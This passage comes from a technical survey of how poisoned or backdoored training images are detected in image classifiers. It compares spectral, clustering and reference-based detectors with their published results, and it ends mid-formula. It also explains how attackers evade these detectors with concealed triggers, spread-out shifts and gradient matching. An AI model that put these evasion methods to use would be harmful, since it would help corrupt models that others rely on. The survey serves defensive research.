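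When 1% of the images are poisoned, the direction of the shift is difficult to find. Suppose the attacker shifts 50 images by 4. Someone who knew the direction could catch 45 of them and wrongly flag only about 16 of the 4,950 clean images. But p(1 − p)|u|² is 0.16, half of what is needed, so the covariance does not reveal the direction. Measuring each image's distance from the centre of the data would not help much either, because the squared distance of a clean image averages 512 and typically varies by 32, while a shift of 4 adds only 16.

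Just above the threshold, the estimated direction is still poor. With 10% of images poisoned and a shift of 2, its overlap with the true direction is only 0.40. A shift of 3 raises the overlap to 0.87. At this larger shift, a detector that used the estimate to catch 90% of poisoned new images would also flag about 9% of clean ones, compared with 4% if it used the true direction.

The smallest shift a test can detect falls with the fourth root of the number of images, so halving it takes 16 times as many images.

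### The Gaussian assumptions

These figures assume that clean features follow bell curves with the same variance in every direction, that images are independent, and that the attacker moves every poisoned image by the same vector. They are also limits for large d and n, so the threshold is less sharp in a real dataset.

Equal variance is the least realistic of these assumptions. Suppose photographs of frogs vary mainly in whether the background is green or brown, with a variance of 9 along that direction. The top direction then describes backgrounds, and the test misses a poisoned direction with a variance of 1.5. *Spectral clustering in the Gaussian mixture block model* (2023) warns that methods based on top directions can fail on groups with unequal variances even when the data are Gaussian. A trainer with a clean reference set can estimate the natural variances and rescale the features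 so that these variances are equal, but the estimates contain errors.

The attacker can also give different images different shifts. If the attacker shifts half of the poisoned images by u and the other half by a vector of the same length at right angles to u, each direction has only about half the extra variance.

### Below the threshold

Detection is sometimes possible even when the covariance method fails. According to Feldman and colleagues, no test can reliably detect a Gaussian signal below the threshold if its direction is completely random. But if the shift affects only a few features, a trainer can set the small entries of the estimated covariance matrix to zero and then look for the top direction. With n images, this works below the threshold when the shift affects at most around √n features, up to a constant factor. For 5,000 images, √n is about 70. An attacker can evade this method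 by spreading the shift over many features.

Poisoned groups also differ from a Gaussian signal because a few images move far and the rest do not move. This makes the distribution along u lopsided, which the variance does not capture. *Phase transitions in spiked matrix estimation* (2018) examines a related problem with a hidden group of 5%. Detection becomes possible in principle at about 0.6 of the signal strength the top-direction method needs, but between 0.6 and 1 the fast algorithms it considers do no better than guessing. *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures* (2018) reports a conjecture that, for Gaussian clusters, no fast algorithm can beat the top-direction method.

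An attack can succeed in this range. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) analyses a linear regression on random data in which an attacker shifts a fraction p of the examples by u and flips their labels. The attack's success depends mainly on p|u|², which is almost the same quantity as in the covariance threshold. With d/n near 0.1 and 1% of the examples poisoned, the paper's formulas give a success rate of about 92% at the threshold and 79% at half the threshold, compared with 50% without poison.

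The regression can learn what the covariance misses because it uses the labels, and the shifted examples are mislabelled. The weights it learns point partly along u, so Granziol and Flynn suggest looking for signs of poisoning in how the trained model responds to its input. This may work less well for strong triggers. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) calculates that the weight a linear model puts on the trigger's direction rises and then falls as the trigger gets stronger. In Granziol and Flynn's formula without regularisation, the peak comes at p|u|² = 1, about three times the covariance threshold in the example with 512 features. A trigger that strong should be easy to find from the covariance.

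### Rare and weak signals

Sometimes a trainer has a score for each image and knows how clean images score, for example because an earlier attack revealed a likely direction. The trainer can then test whether slightly too many of the scores are high. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed a test for this from a story told by the statistician John Tukey, in which a young researcher runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

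Tukey proposed measuring the excess in standard deviations. If a fraction F of n tests is significant at level α, the excess is

√n (F − α) / √(α(1 − α))

which is −0.43 for the young researcher. Donoho and Jin's *higher criticism* calculates this for every level up to some maximum, such as 50%, and takes the largest value. The trainer then doesn't need to know in advance how many images are poisoned or how far their scores have moved.

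In a later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), Donoho and Jin simulated sets of a million scores and shifted 0.1% of the scores by two standard deviations. Higher criticism clearly separated these sets from sets with no shifted scores. About 22,750 unshifted scores exceed 2 by chance, with a typical fluctuation of 149, and the shifted ones add roughly 480, or 3.2 times that fluctuation. Only about 1,350 unshifted scores exceed 3, with a fluctuation of 37, and the shifted ones add about 157, or 4.3 times that fluctuation. The evidence is therefore stronger at 3 than at 2, the size of the shift. Nine out of ten scores above 3 are still unshifted, so the test can show that a set is poisoned without identifying the poisoned images.

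The 2004 paper also gives the limit of detection. Write the poisoned fraction as n^(−β) and the shift as √(2r ln n). For large n, reliable detection requires

- r > β − ½ if β is between ½ and ¾
- r > (1 − √(1 − β))² if β is between ¾ and 1

Higher criticism detects poisoning when the shift is above this limit, and no test can detect it below. For 5,000 images with 1% poisoned, β is 0.54 and the shift must exceed about 0.83. With 0.1% poisoned, it must exceed about 2.3. These thresholds are rough at this sample size, but they are far below the 5.7 that the covariance method needs at 1%. Higher criticism can detect smaller shifts because it uses a known direction and a known distribution of clean scores.

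An error in that distribution can easily cause a false alarm. In the simulation with a million scores, if the clean scores were spread just 1% more widely than the trainer assumed, about 138 extra clean images would exceed 3, nearly as many as the poison adds. Donoho and Jin found that scores in gene data did not follow the theoretical curve, so they rescaled them using their observed average and spread. If a trainer does the same with a poisoned set, the poisoned images affect the estimated average and spread, but hardly at all when they make up only 0.1% of the set.

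### Detecting every possible backdoor

Pichler and colleagues also asked whether one detector could work against all backdoors. They gave the detector the whole training set and the exact clean distribution, but no information about the attacker's distribution except that it differs greatly from the clean one. They proved that if there are infinitely many possible images, every such detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and attack, even if it also has extra clean images.

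Two very different distributions can be impossible to tell apart from a small sample. Suppose clean images are drawn evenly from an enormous catalogue of pictures, and the attacker draws from a secret list containing 0.1% of that catalogue. The total variation distance is 0.999, so someone with the list could spot nearly every poisoned image. Without the list, every poisoned image looks like an ordinary entry in the catalogue. The detector's only clue is that the attacker's pictures repeat sooner, and repeats become likely only when the number of images approaches the square root of the length of the list.

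For a finite number K of possible images, and with a distance of at least 1 − β, where β is now the permitted overlap, the training set needs roughly

N ≥ √(βK ln(1/(2α)))

images for the error to be at most α. Pichler and colleagues counted every possible arrangement of pixel values. For α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, they found that CIFAR-10 would need at least 10^3697 images and ImageNet at least 10^181252. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the bound is about 10.

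These numbers are less discouraging for practical detectors than they sound, because almost all possible pixel arrangements look like static, and no real dataset is drawn evenly from them. The theorem also lets the clean distribution vary, so it does not rule out a detector that works well on natural photographs but fails on other data. And it does not require the poisoned images to be faint perturbations of clean ones, or even to change what a model learns. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific cases, and conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the data or the attacker.

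They also proved that detection is possible when K is small enough. If a detector sorts images into ten types and an attacker replaces 10% of the images, their formula guarantees an error of at most 10% with about 26,500 images. The guarantee requires that poisoned and clean images almost never fall into the same types, so the trainer has to choose a measurement that separates them.

An attacker who knows what a test measures can poison the data without changing that measurement. Pichler and colleagues built a small example with 150 points in two dimensions and a detector that projects them onto a fixed line. The attacker moved half of the points and flipped their labels without changing the distribution along the line. The detector did not flag the data, but the attack shifted the boundary that a classifier learned from it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026)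 proves that when attackers supply a finished model rather than training images, some backdoors are undetectable even with unlimited computing power.

### Triggers as ordinary features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) uses examples to argue that a planted trigger need not differ from a natural feature. In one, computer-generated hats were pasted onto ImageNet photographs of cats, and the labels were left unchanged. A network trained on the altered dataset became more likely to classify other animals as cats if they wore hats. Real image collections also contain some photographs of cats in hats.

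Some backdoors arise without poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and Khaddaj and colleagues cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers. A detector that looks only for patterns that strongly influence a model therefore can't distinguish a planted trigger from a natural one.

The argument assumes that the trainer knows nothing about how natural images are distributed. Someone who knew that about one cat photograph in a thousand contains a hat would be suspicious of a set in which one in twenty does. A pasted hat may also leave traces in the pixels that a tennis ball really in the scene would not. The examples therefore show that a pattern's effect on the model cannot prove that someone planted it, though deliberate changes to pixels may still be detectable.

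Khaddaj and colleagues group existing defences by what they assume:

- Poisoned and clean images form separate groups in feature space. An attacker can design poisons that do not.
- The trigger has a certain shape or size. A hat may not fit the description.
- Poisoned images do not help the model classify clean ones. Clean-label poisons can break this rule.
- Features found in many images are enough for good accuracy. Real datasets often contain important features that are rare.

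"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" proposes assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. It defines a feature's strength as the change in a model's output on images with that feature when one more such image is added to the training set. The paper argues that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better backdoor, so there would be no basis for singling out the trigger.

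To measure strength, one study trained 100,000 small networks for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, usually on random halves of the data. In one attack, 1.5% of the images had a trigger and a wrong label, and the trained network classified only 19.9% of triggered test images correctly. Removing the 10% of training images with the highest scores raised accuracy on triggered images to 85.1% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 86.6% to 85.1%. Because only 1.5% of the training images were poisoned, at least 85% of the removed images must have been clean.

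The assumption failed at first for an attack that poisoned 5% of the images. Half of the dataset contained enough poison for a model to learn the backdoor fully, so one more poisoned image made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. The method worked once the researchers trained on random 30% subsets.

### Must an effective attack be detectable?

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that an attack that works can always be detected, which looks like the opposite of what Pichler and colleagues found. Their test needs a training set known to be clean as well as the suspect one. For a given image, it determines which labels are plausible according to each set, and raises an alarm if no label is plausible according to both.

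The method rates how plausible a label is by comparing the image with the other examples under that label. If a label counts as plausible when its rating is above 5%, the share of images for which two independent clean sets have no plausible label in common should be at most 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%. This guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the examples in each set carries no information.

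The proof depends on how Esfandiari and colleagues define an effective attack. For an image with the trigger, the clean set must make the attacker's label implausible, and the poisoned set must make every other label implausible. No label is then plausible under both sets, so the alarm follows almost directly from the definition. The two results are compatible because Pichler and colleagues place no such condition on the attack and do not give their detector a matching clean training set.

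Esfandiari and colleagues tested 500 poisoned and 500 clean images held out of training. Against the gradient matching attack, which succeeded in 35% of cases, the test missed 9% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. When the trigger was a visible patch on CIFAR-10 images, the test flagged 9.8% of patched images even when the two training sets were identical and contained no poison. Those alarms came from the patched images' unusual look.

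## Finding poisoned groups in a trained network's features

A trainer who does not know what an attacker changed can train a network on the suspect images and look for a group that the network represents differently from the rest. This approach assumes that the poisoned and clean images of a class form distinguishable groups in feature space, a property called *feature separation* here and latent separability in the literature. Backdoors often meet this assumption because of how networks learn.

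### Why training separates poisoned images

Suppose an attacker adds a grey pixel to 500 photographs of airplanes and labels them as birds. Nothing else in these photographs suggests a bird, so a network can fit the labels most easily by giving the pixel a large effect on its features. Tran, Li and Mądry argue in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) that training therefore amplifies the trigger, which here is the grey pixel. When they ran their detector on the raw images, the trigger was too weak to find, but it stood out in the network's later layers.

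Training also makes a network's features less sensitive to some natural variation. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) merged handwritten 7s, 8s and 9s into one class, so the network did not have to learn to tell them apart. They then added 4s, 5s and 6s with a trigger, labelled as the merged class. In feature space, the poisoned digits lay close to clean 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much harder to tell from one another. With ordinary digit classes and 10% poison, dividing each class in two by its pixels put 59% of the images in the right group, compared with 99.97% when dividing it by the network's features.

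The argument is weaker for clean-label poisons, because a bird with a grey pixel already looks like a bird.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' method, *activation clustering*, needs no trusted data. The trainer trains a network on the suspect set, records the feature vector of every training image and sorts the vectors by class. Within each class, the method reduces every vector to ten numbers and splits the vectors into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearer of two centres and adjusts the centres until they stop moving.

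K-means always returns two clusters, even from a clean class, so the trainer has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three ways:

- **Size.** If 15% of a class is poisoned, the clusters should contain about 15% and 85% of it. Clean classes mostly split near the middle, but one class of clean 4s split 30/70. A class of road warning signs that really was poisoned split 29/71.
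- **Distinctness.** The *silhouette score* compares each image's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other one. It is near 0 when the clusters overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. Clean classes scored up to 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33. The warning signs scored 0.09 with and without poison.
- **Reclassification.** The trainer removes a cluster, trains a new network on the rest and asks it to classify the removed images. Stop signs with a false speed-limit label now come out as stop signs. For each cluster, the researchers divided the number of images that received their own label by the number that received the most common other label. This ratio was at least 3.5 for clean clusters and at most 0.13 for poisoned ones.

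Reclassification was clearly the best of the three, but it requires an extra training run and relies on the poisoned images being mislabeled. A clean-label poison shows a real member of its class, so the new network may well assign it the label it already has.

K-means splits a class along its largest difference, which in a varied class may be the background or the pose. The method did much worse in later tests than in the first ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the two groups do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that silhouette scores for sets with and without triggered images overlapped, and that many of the clean sets had the higher scores. Han and colleagues tried activation clustering against Wicked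 Oddities, a clean-label attack that selects the most useful images of a class to poison. Cleaning changed the success rate by no more than one percentage point in all three versions of the attack.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues look for a direction instead of a cluster. For each class, they compute the average feature vector m and the direction v along which the vectors vary most. An image x with features f(x) then gets the score

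((f(x) − m) · v)²

and the trainer removes the images with the highest scores and retrains from scratch. This is the top-direction method whose detection threshold the previous section calculated. Tran and colleagues proved a guarantee that needs no bell curves. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and a fraction ε of the class is poisoned, the scores separate nearly all the poisoned images from the clean ones whenever the squared distance between the group averages is at least 6σ²/ε. For 5% poison, this is a distance of about 11σ.

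The singular value of a direction measures how much a set of vectors spreads along it. In their measurements, the three largest singular values for clean photographs of birds were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. After the researchers added airplanes labelled as birds, the three largest were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The second and third of these nearly match the first and second for the clean photographs, so the poison appears to have added a new direction with a larger singular value than the natural ones. If its singular value had been 1,000, two natural directions would have ranked above it, and a method that examines only the top direction would have missed it.

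In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the method left at most 7 of 500 poisoned images. With 250 poisoned images, it left up to 57, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2%. To test a more varied class, the researchers merged cats and dogs into "pets" and added poisoned cars, all of which the method removed.

The algorithm also removed many clean images. The trainer does not know which class the attacker chose, so the algorithm removes images from every class. From each class, it removes 1.5 times as many images as the trainer thinks an attacker might have added. For 250 poisoned images and ten classes, that is 3,750 removals, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

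### SPECTRE

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) retested the spectral signatures defence, using trucks labelled as deer as the poisoned images. With 250 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 89% of the time without the defence and 88% with it. With 125, the defence raised the success rate from 63% to 83%, because it discarded clean deer and left the poisoned images in place. The poison lay along a direction in which clean images vary much less than they do in other directions.

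One remedy is to rescale the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction, which statisticians call *whitening*. In the previous section's example, frog backgrounds had a variance of 9, which masked a poisoned direction with a variance of 1.5. If clean frogs have a variance of 1 along the poisoned direction, dividing each variance by its clean value gives 1 for the background and 1.5 for the trigger, so the trigger ranks first.

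But the trainer doesn't have the clean values, and estimating them from the poisoned set would give 9/9 = 1 and 1.5/1.5 = 1, which hides the poison completely. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that after whitening this way, the top direction is random. SPECTRE therefore uses a *robust* estimate, which limits the influence of a minority of unusual points. In one test with 125 poisoned images, the defense removed 124 of them with the robust estimate and none with the ordinary one.

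Robust estimation needs far more images than features. The networks in these tests gave each image 4,096 features, and a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 images. SPECTRE therefore keeps only the k directions with the greatest variance before estimating. Too small a k may discard the poison's direction, while too large a k adds directions with extreme clean values that distort the estimate. Keeping 20 directions removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in the worst case. Choosing k automatically removed 98.2% on average and 87.1% in the worst case.

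The final score is a compromise between an image's total distance from the average and its distance along the top direction. If h is the whitened feature vector and Σ the covariance matrix of all the whitened vectors, the score is

hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

where Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries and ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance. With α = 0, every direction counts equally, and as α grows, the top direction dominates. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4. This mattered when they gave different groups of poisoned images different triggers, which spreads the poison over several directions. Across their single-pixel and striped triggers, attack success after cleaning never exceeded 0.4%.

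SPECTRE still assumes that clean features roughly follow a bell curve, that the trainer can guess the amount of poison, and that most images in the class are clean.

### SCR: comparing each image with clean references

One estimate of natural variation for a whole class is a blunt instrument, because two clean frogs can differ from the average in completely different ways. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, published in November, instead estimate what each image's features would be without poison. They need a clean reference set, by default 30 images per class. The method has six steps:

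1. Train a network on the suspect set, and compute features for the suspect images and the references.
2. For each suspect image with features h, find the mixture of same-class references that comes closest to it. The weights α_j cannot be negative and must sum to 1. They minimise ‖h − Σ α_j h_j‖² + λ‖α‖², where h_j are the references' features and the second term discourages reliance on a few references.
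3. Subtract the mixture from h. The remainder, r, is the *residual*.
4. In each class, look for a shift that many residuals share. The model is that a fraction π of the residuals are centred on some vector u and the rest on zero, and an algorithm estimates π and u.
5. Compare the length of u across classes. A class is suspicious if its value exceeds the median by more than ten times the median deviation.
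6. In suspicious classes, score each image by the component of r along u, and flag it if the score is higher than the references make plausible.

The toy network from the first section shows what the second and third steps achieve. Suppose its two frogs, (4, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 2), are the references and λ is zero. Their average is (3.5, 1, 1). A clean frog at (4, 1, 0) is 1.1 from this average and a poisoned one at (3.5, 2.5, 1) is 1.5 from it, so distance from the average hardly distinguishes them. If each image is instead compared with its own mixture of the references, the clean frog's residual is zero and the poisoned frog's is still (0, 1.5, 0).

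Yang and colleagues tested SCR against twelve backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, and against nine of those attacks on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Four of the twelve attacks leave the poisoned images correctly labelled. SCR detected at least 98% of the poisoned images in each of the 30 combinations of attack and dataset. The table gives the average detection and false positive rates, in per cent, for SCR and eight other methods.

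| Detector | What it examines | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | Changes in predictions when parts of the network are switched off | 74.1 / 19.9 | 54.8 / 2.5 | 53.0 / 4.1 |
| SCAn | Groups within a class, assuming all classes vary alike | 40.0 / 0.0 | 65.9 / 0.0 | 65.7 / 0.0 |
| Beatrix | Relations between features | 81.2 / 3.9 | 37.4 / 3.7 | 53.7 / 10.6 |
| FLARE | Features from many layers | 41.3 / 10.3 | 52.7 / 1.1 | 33.3 / 0.3 |
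| AGPD | Directions of the network's gradients | 71.2 / 4.1 | 43.3 / 0.2 | 63.9 / 15.8 |
| Confusion training | Which images a network still fits when given false labels | 80.3 / 2.8 | 62.0 / 1.3 | 87.0 / 1.2 |
| SPECTRE | Whitened features | 86.0 / 3.1 | 65.6 / 0.6 | 66.1 / 0.3 |
| SAM-Beatrix | As Beatrix, after training that amplifies backdoors | 83.2 / 5.0 | 68.8 / 5.1 | 77.8 / 5.0 |
| SCR | Residuals from clean references | 99.7 / 2.0 | 99.9 / 0.4 | 99.8 / 0.2 |

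The competing methods' averages mostly combine near-perfect results with complete failures. Confusion training found every poisoned image in four of the CIFAR-10 attacks and none in two others. SCAn failed to identify the poisoned class in seven of the twelve attacks. In the other five, it found at least 90% of the poisoned images and flagged almost no clean ones.

Three of the CIFAR-100 attacks also have strange settings. They poison 5% of the whole training set and give every poisoned image the same false label, which puts about 2,500 poisoned images into a class with 500 clean ones. Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the class to examine and the number of images to flag. It caught between 81.7% and 82.9% of the poison, while picking 2,500 of the 3,000 images at random would have caught about 83%. SPECTRE's robust estimate cannot work when most of the class is poisoned, but anyone looking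 through the class would see that five in six images had the wrong label. SCR's results on the clean-label attacks and on attacks with less poison are more informative, and it detected nearly all the poison there too.

### Class screening and the shared direction

Without step 5, SCR's detection rate stays the same, but its average false positive rate rises from at most 1.96% to between 47% and 63%, depending on the dataset. Only about 1% of clean images should score above the threshold in step 6, but far more do because the algorithm chooses u to fit the suspect images. With thousands of features, it can always find a direction along which many suspect images score high by chance, much as a detector that searches every sign pattern will find one that matches the noise. The algorithm doesn't use the references to choose that direction, so they score lower along it and the threshold ends up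 too low.

Screening limits this problem to the suspicious classes but does not solve it there. Yang and colleagues describe an example on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean-label poisons, in which only the attacked class failed the screening. SCR wrongly flagged 2.44% of all clean images, or about 1,200. All of them came from the attacked class, which had 4,500 clean images, so SCR flagged about 27% of the clean images in that class, and only about 29% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Removing clean images also hurts the retrained network. On CIFAR-10, its average accuracy on the attacked class was 92.95%, compared with 95.26% after removing exactly the poisoned images. Accuracy over all classes differed by only 0.3 points, and attack success fell below 1% on all three datasets.

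The direction of the residual matters as much as the screening. Scoring images by the size of r instead of its component along u lowered average detection to 70% on CIFAR-10, 16% on CIFAR-100 and 25% on Tiny ImageNet. A clean frog in an unusual pose may have a large residual because it is hard to rebuild from 30 references. However, its residual points in a different direction from those of other clean frogs, while the poisoned images' residuals share a component.

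The individual mixtures also improve detection. Replacing them with the class average cut the detection rate to 91%, 77% and 44% on the three datasets. Using only the nearest reference cut it to 18% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on the other two, perhaps because one reference leaves so much natural variation in the residuals that no class stands out.

On the unpoisoned datasets, SCR flagged none of the 310 classes. This is good evidence that ordinary differences between photographs do not trigger it. The evidence is weaker for messier collections, since Yang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless variation can also produce a shared shift. If half the pictures of sailing boats came from one photo agency and carried its watermark, SCR might well flag them.

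The averages above exclude an attack designed specifically against SCR, which the researchers tested separately. Step 5 also creates a weakness. An attacker who poisons most of the classes raises the median that SCR compares each class to, so none may stand out. Yang and colleagues assume a single target class and leave attacks on several classes to future work.

### Learning from a few known poisons

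SCR looks for a shift that a trigger produces in many images. Attacks such as gradient matching have no trigger, and Yang and colleagues did not include them in their main comparison. SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in October 2026, handles these attacks, but the trainer must already have found some of the poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, it uses two verified clean images from each of the ten classes and two verified poisoned images.

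Training a classifier on 22 images would be hopeless, so SAGE trains its feature extractor on CIFAR-100 and then takes a weighted vote. If s_j is the similarity between a suspect image and verified image j, and g_j is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a clean image, the suspect's score is

Σ g_j exp(τs_j) / Σ exp(τs_j)

and SAGE removes it if the score is at least 0.5. The number τ, which the extractor learns in training, controls how much the most similar images dominate. An image equally similar to all 22 scores 2/22, or 9%. To reach 50%, each verified poison must count ten times as much as each clean image. With τ = 13, one of the values that Han and colleagues report, this takes an advantage of ln(10)/13 ≈ 0.18 in similarity, on a scale that runs from −1 to 1.

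Against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching on CIFAR-10, SAGE found on average at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and removed about 270 to 510 clean ones. An extractor that merely recognised the attacked class would have flagged thousands of clean images, so SAGE's extractor must respond to something in the perturbations. But on Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only about half the poisoned images. Against backdoors, it cut the success of Narcissus, a clean-label attack, from 91% to 13%, but one version of Wicked Oddities still succeeded 46% of the time.

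In one series of tests, SAGE removed roughly 200 clean images when it was given the same number of verified clean examples from every class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when those examples were drawn at random. A random draw can leave a class without any verified clean examples, and then nothing lowers the scores of its images.

A trainer might obtain two verified poisoned images by investigating an attack that has already succeeded. These images help only if the remaining poisoned images resemble them. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, which would weaken the attack somewhat, but they have not tested this.

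### Where clean references come from

SCR used 3,000 references for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, in each case 6% of the training set's size. Drawing them from the suspect set is risky because if 10% of a class is poisoned, 30 images picked from it at random have only about a 4% chance of all being clean. A poisoned reference would undermine SCR. If the reference set in the toy example included a frog at (3.5, 2.5, 1), the poisoned frog would match it exactly and its residual would be zero.

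*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured how poisoned images in a supposedly clean reference set affect other defences. A detector that examines the frequencies in an image caught 99.95% of poisoned images when it had 100 clean references, but 3% when one of the 100 was poisoned. A method for removing backdoors from a finished network cut the attack's success rate to 13% with 1,000 clean images, but the rate was 82% when eight of those images were poisoned.

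People can't reliably pick out clean references either. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues mentioned in the first section, 48 professional annotators each inspected 1,000 small images, 100 of them poisoned. They caught about 92% of images that had only a false label, but did little better than chance when the attacker had changed only the pixels. Zeng and colleagues also tested five automatic methods for selecting 1,000 clean images, and none was reliable. One method picks the images with the lowest spectral-signature scores. When the Narcissus attack had poisoned 10% of the target class, 94% of the images this method picked from that class were clean, compared with 90% for a random choice.

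Meta-Sift, a method from Zeng and colleagues, looks for the split of the dataset on which a network trained on one part does worst on the other. A network trained only on clean images has not learned the trigger or the false labels, so it should make many errors on poisoned images. Trying every split is impossible, so a second, small network gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 according to how badly the first network fits it, and the two train together. The process is repeated several times to reduce the effect of chance. Zeng and colleagues report that, under a wide range of attacks, the images it selected as clean included no poisoned ones.

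Han and colleagues got poor results when they used Meta-Sift to find poison instead. They discarded the 1,000 images it ranked as least likely to be clean, and these included at most 105 of the 500 poisoned ones. The two findings are compatible, because selecting a few hundred safe images is easier than finding every bad one. But Meta-Sift depends on poisoned images being hard to predict from clean ones. A trainer who uses it to supply SCR with clean images therefore relies twice on poisoned images being separable from clean ones in some way, and an attack that defeats Meta-Sift may also spoil SCR.

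References from elsewhere, such as the trainer's own photographs, avoid this risk but may differ from the suspect images in camera, compression and style. Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and SCR all sort images by label before comparing them, and their tests used datasets with at most 200 labels and images no larger than 64 by 64 pixels. Pictures from the web come with captions instead of labels, and a caption such as "Sunday at the lake" might describe a dog, a boat or a family, so it is unclear which groups would need references.

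## Poisoned images whose features resemble clean ones

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all need poisoned images to have different features from clean images of the same class. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that a backdoor attacker who controls only a few training images can shrink this difference enough to defeat these detectors, but the researchers could not eliminate it.

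### Why backdoors usually leave a group

Qi and colleagues offer two intuitive explanations for the separation but don't prove them. The first, from Tran and colleagues, is that training amplifies the trigger, which gives all the poisoned images a large shared shift in their features. The second is that the network learns the trigger as a separate rule. It can then fit the false labels without using the rest of the image, so training doesn't push it to represent a frog labelled as an airplane the way it represents real airplanes.

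Qi and colleagues designed an attack that works against both tendencies. The attacker adds the trigger to some extra images and leaves their labels correct, so the network's prediction comes to depend on the rest of the image as well as the trigger. The attacker also uses fainter and more varied triggers in the training images than in the images that later activate the backdoor. The variety scatters the poisoned images in feature space, and the stronger trigger used later makes up for some of the lost effect.

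The researchers tested four detectors on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled poisons, or 0.3% of the training set. The trigger was either a picture blended faintly into the whole image or a small patch. The table shows each attack's success rate without a detector and the share of mislabelled poisons each detector removed, both in per cent.

| Attack | Success | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
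|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended, ordinary | 89.0 | 53.8 | 0 | 0 | 96.4 |
| Blended, concealed | 76.5 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Patches, ordinary | 100.0 | 62.7 | 0 | 92.0 | 94.7 |
| Patches, concealed | 98.8 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only some of these failures are evidence that concealment works. Activation clustering's failure is not, because it also missed the ordinary versions of both attacks. The clearest evidence comes from SPECTRE, which removed about 95% of the ordinary poisons and almost none of the concealed ones. After SPECTRE cleaned the data, the ordinary blended attack succeeded 5.7% of the time and the concealed one 69.0%.

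The results were similar on 224-by-224-pixel images from ten ImageNet classes, where SPECTRE removed all the ordinary poisons but none of the concealed ones. They were less clear on traffic signs, where SPECTRE missed even the ordinary blended poisons, and on CIFAR-10 with a different network, where spectral signatures removed more than half of the concealed poisons.

Attacks that evade these four detectors may still fail against other defenses. Qi and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a possible trigger from the trained model and then trains the model to ignore it. This cut the concealed patch attack's success rate to 2.2%, but the blended attack still succeeded 72.4% of the time. SCR, a newer detector, found nearly all the poisoned images in every attack in its main comparison.

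### The difference that remained

Qi and colleagues measured the remaining separation by using known labels for the poisoned and clean images to fit the flat boundary in feature space that best divided them. The two groups were much closer together than in ordinary attacks, but their distributions still differed. Other researchers had made the groups indistinguishable by controlling the whole training process. Qi and colleagues left open whether poisoned images alone can achieve this.

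A detector that relies on covariance can miss a difference that would be visible to someone who knew which images were poisoned. The network in these tests had 64 features, and the attacked class had 5,000 clean images and 150 mislabelled ones. Under the idealised assumptions used earlier, the poison's direction shows up in the covariance only if the shift exceeds about 2.0 standard deviations. At that shift, even someone who knew the direction would have to flag about 24% of the clean images to catch 90% of the poisoned ones.

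With 1,000 mislabelled images, the threshold drops to about 0.9. This may be one reason the concealment became much less effective when Qi and colleagues used that many. They also suggest that a network that encounters a trigger this often learns a strong response to it anyway. Using fewer poisons without the other changes was not enough to hide them, since SPECTRE still removed 84% of the ordinary blended poisons when there were only 50.

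### Poisons with no shared pattern

An attacker who wants to change the answer for a single image does not need a trigger. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced gradient matching, one of the strongest clean-label attacks. A *gradient* describes how the network's error on an image changes with each weight, and training uses it to adjust the weights. To make a network call a photograph of an otter a dog, the attacker perturbs correctly labelled dog photographs so that, together, they adjust the weights in nearly the same direction as that photograph would if it were in the training set with the label "dog".

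If g_t is the gradient for the otter labelled "dog" and g_i is the gradient for poisoned photograph i, the attacker minimises

1 − (g_t · Σ g_i) / (‖g_t‖ ‖Σ g_i‖)

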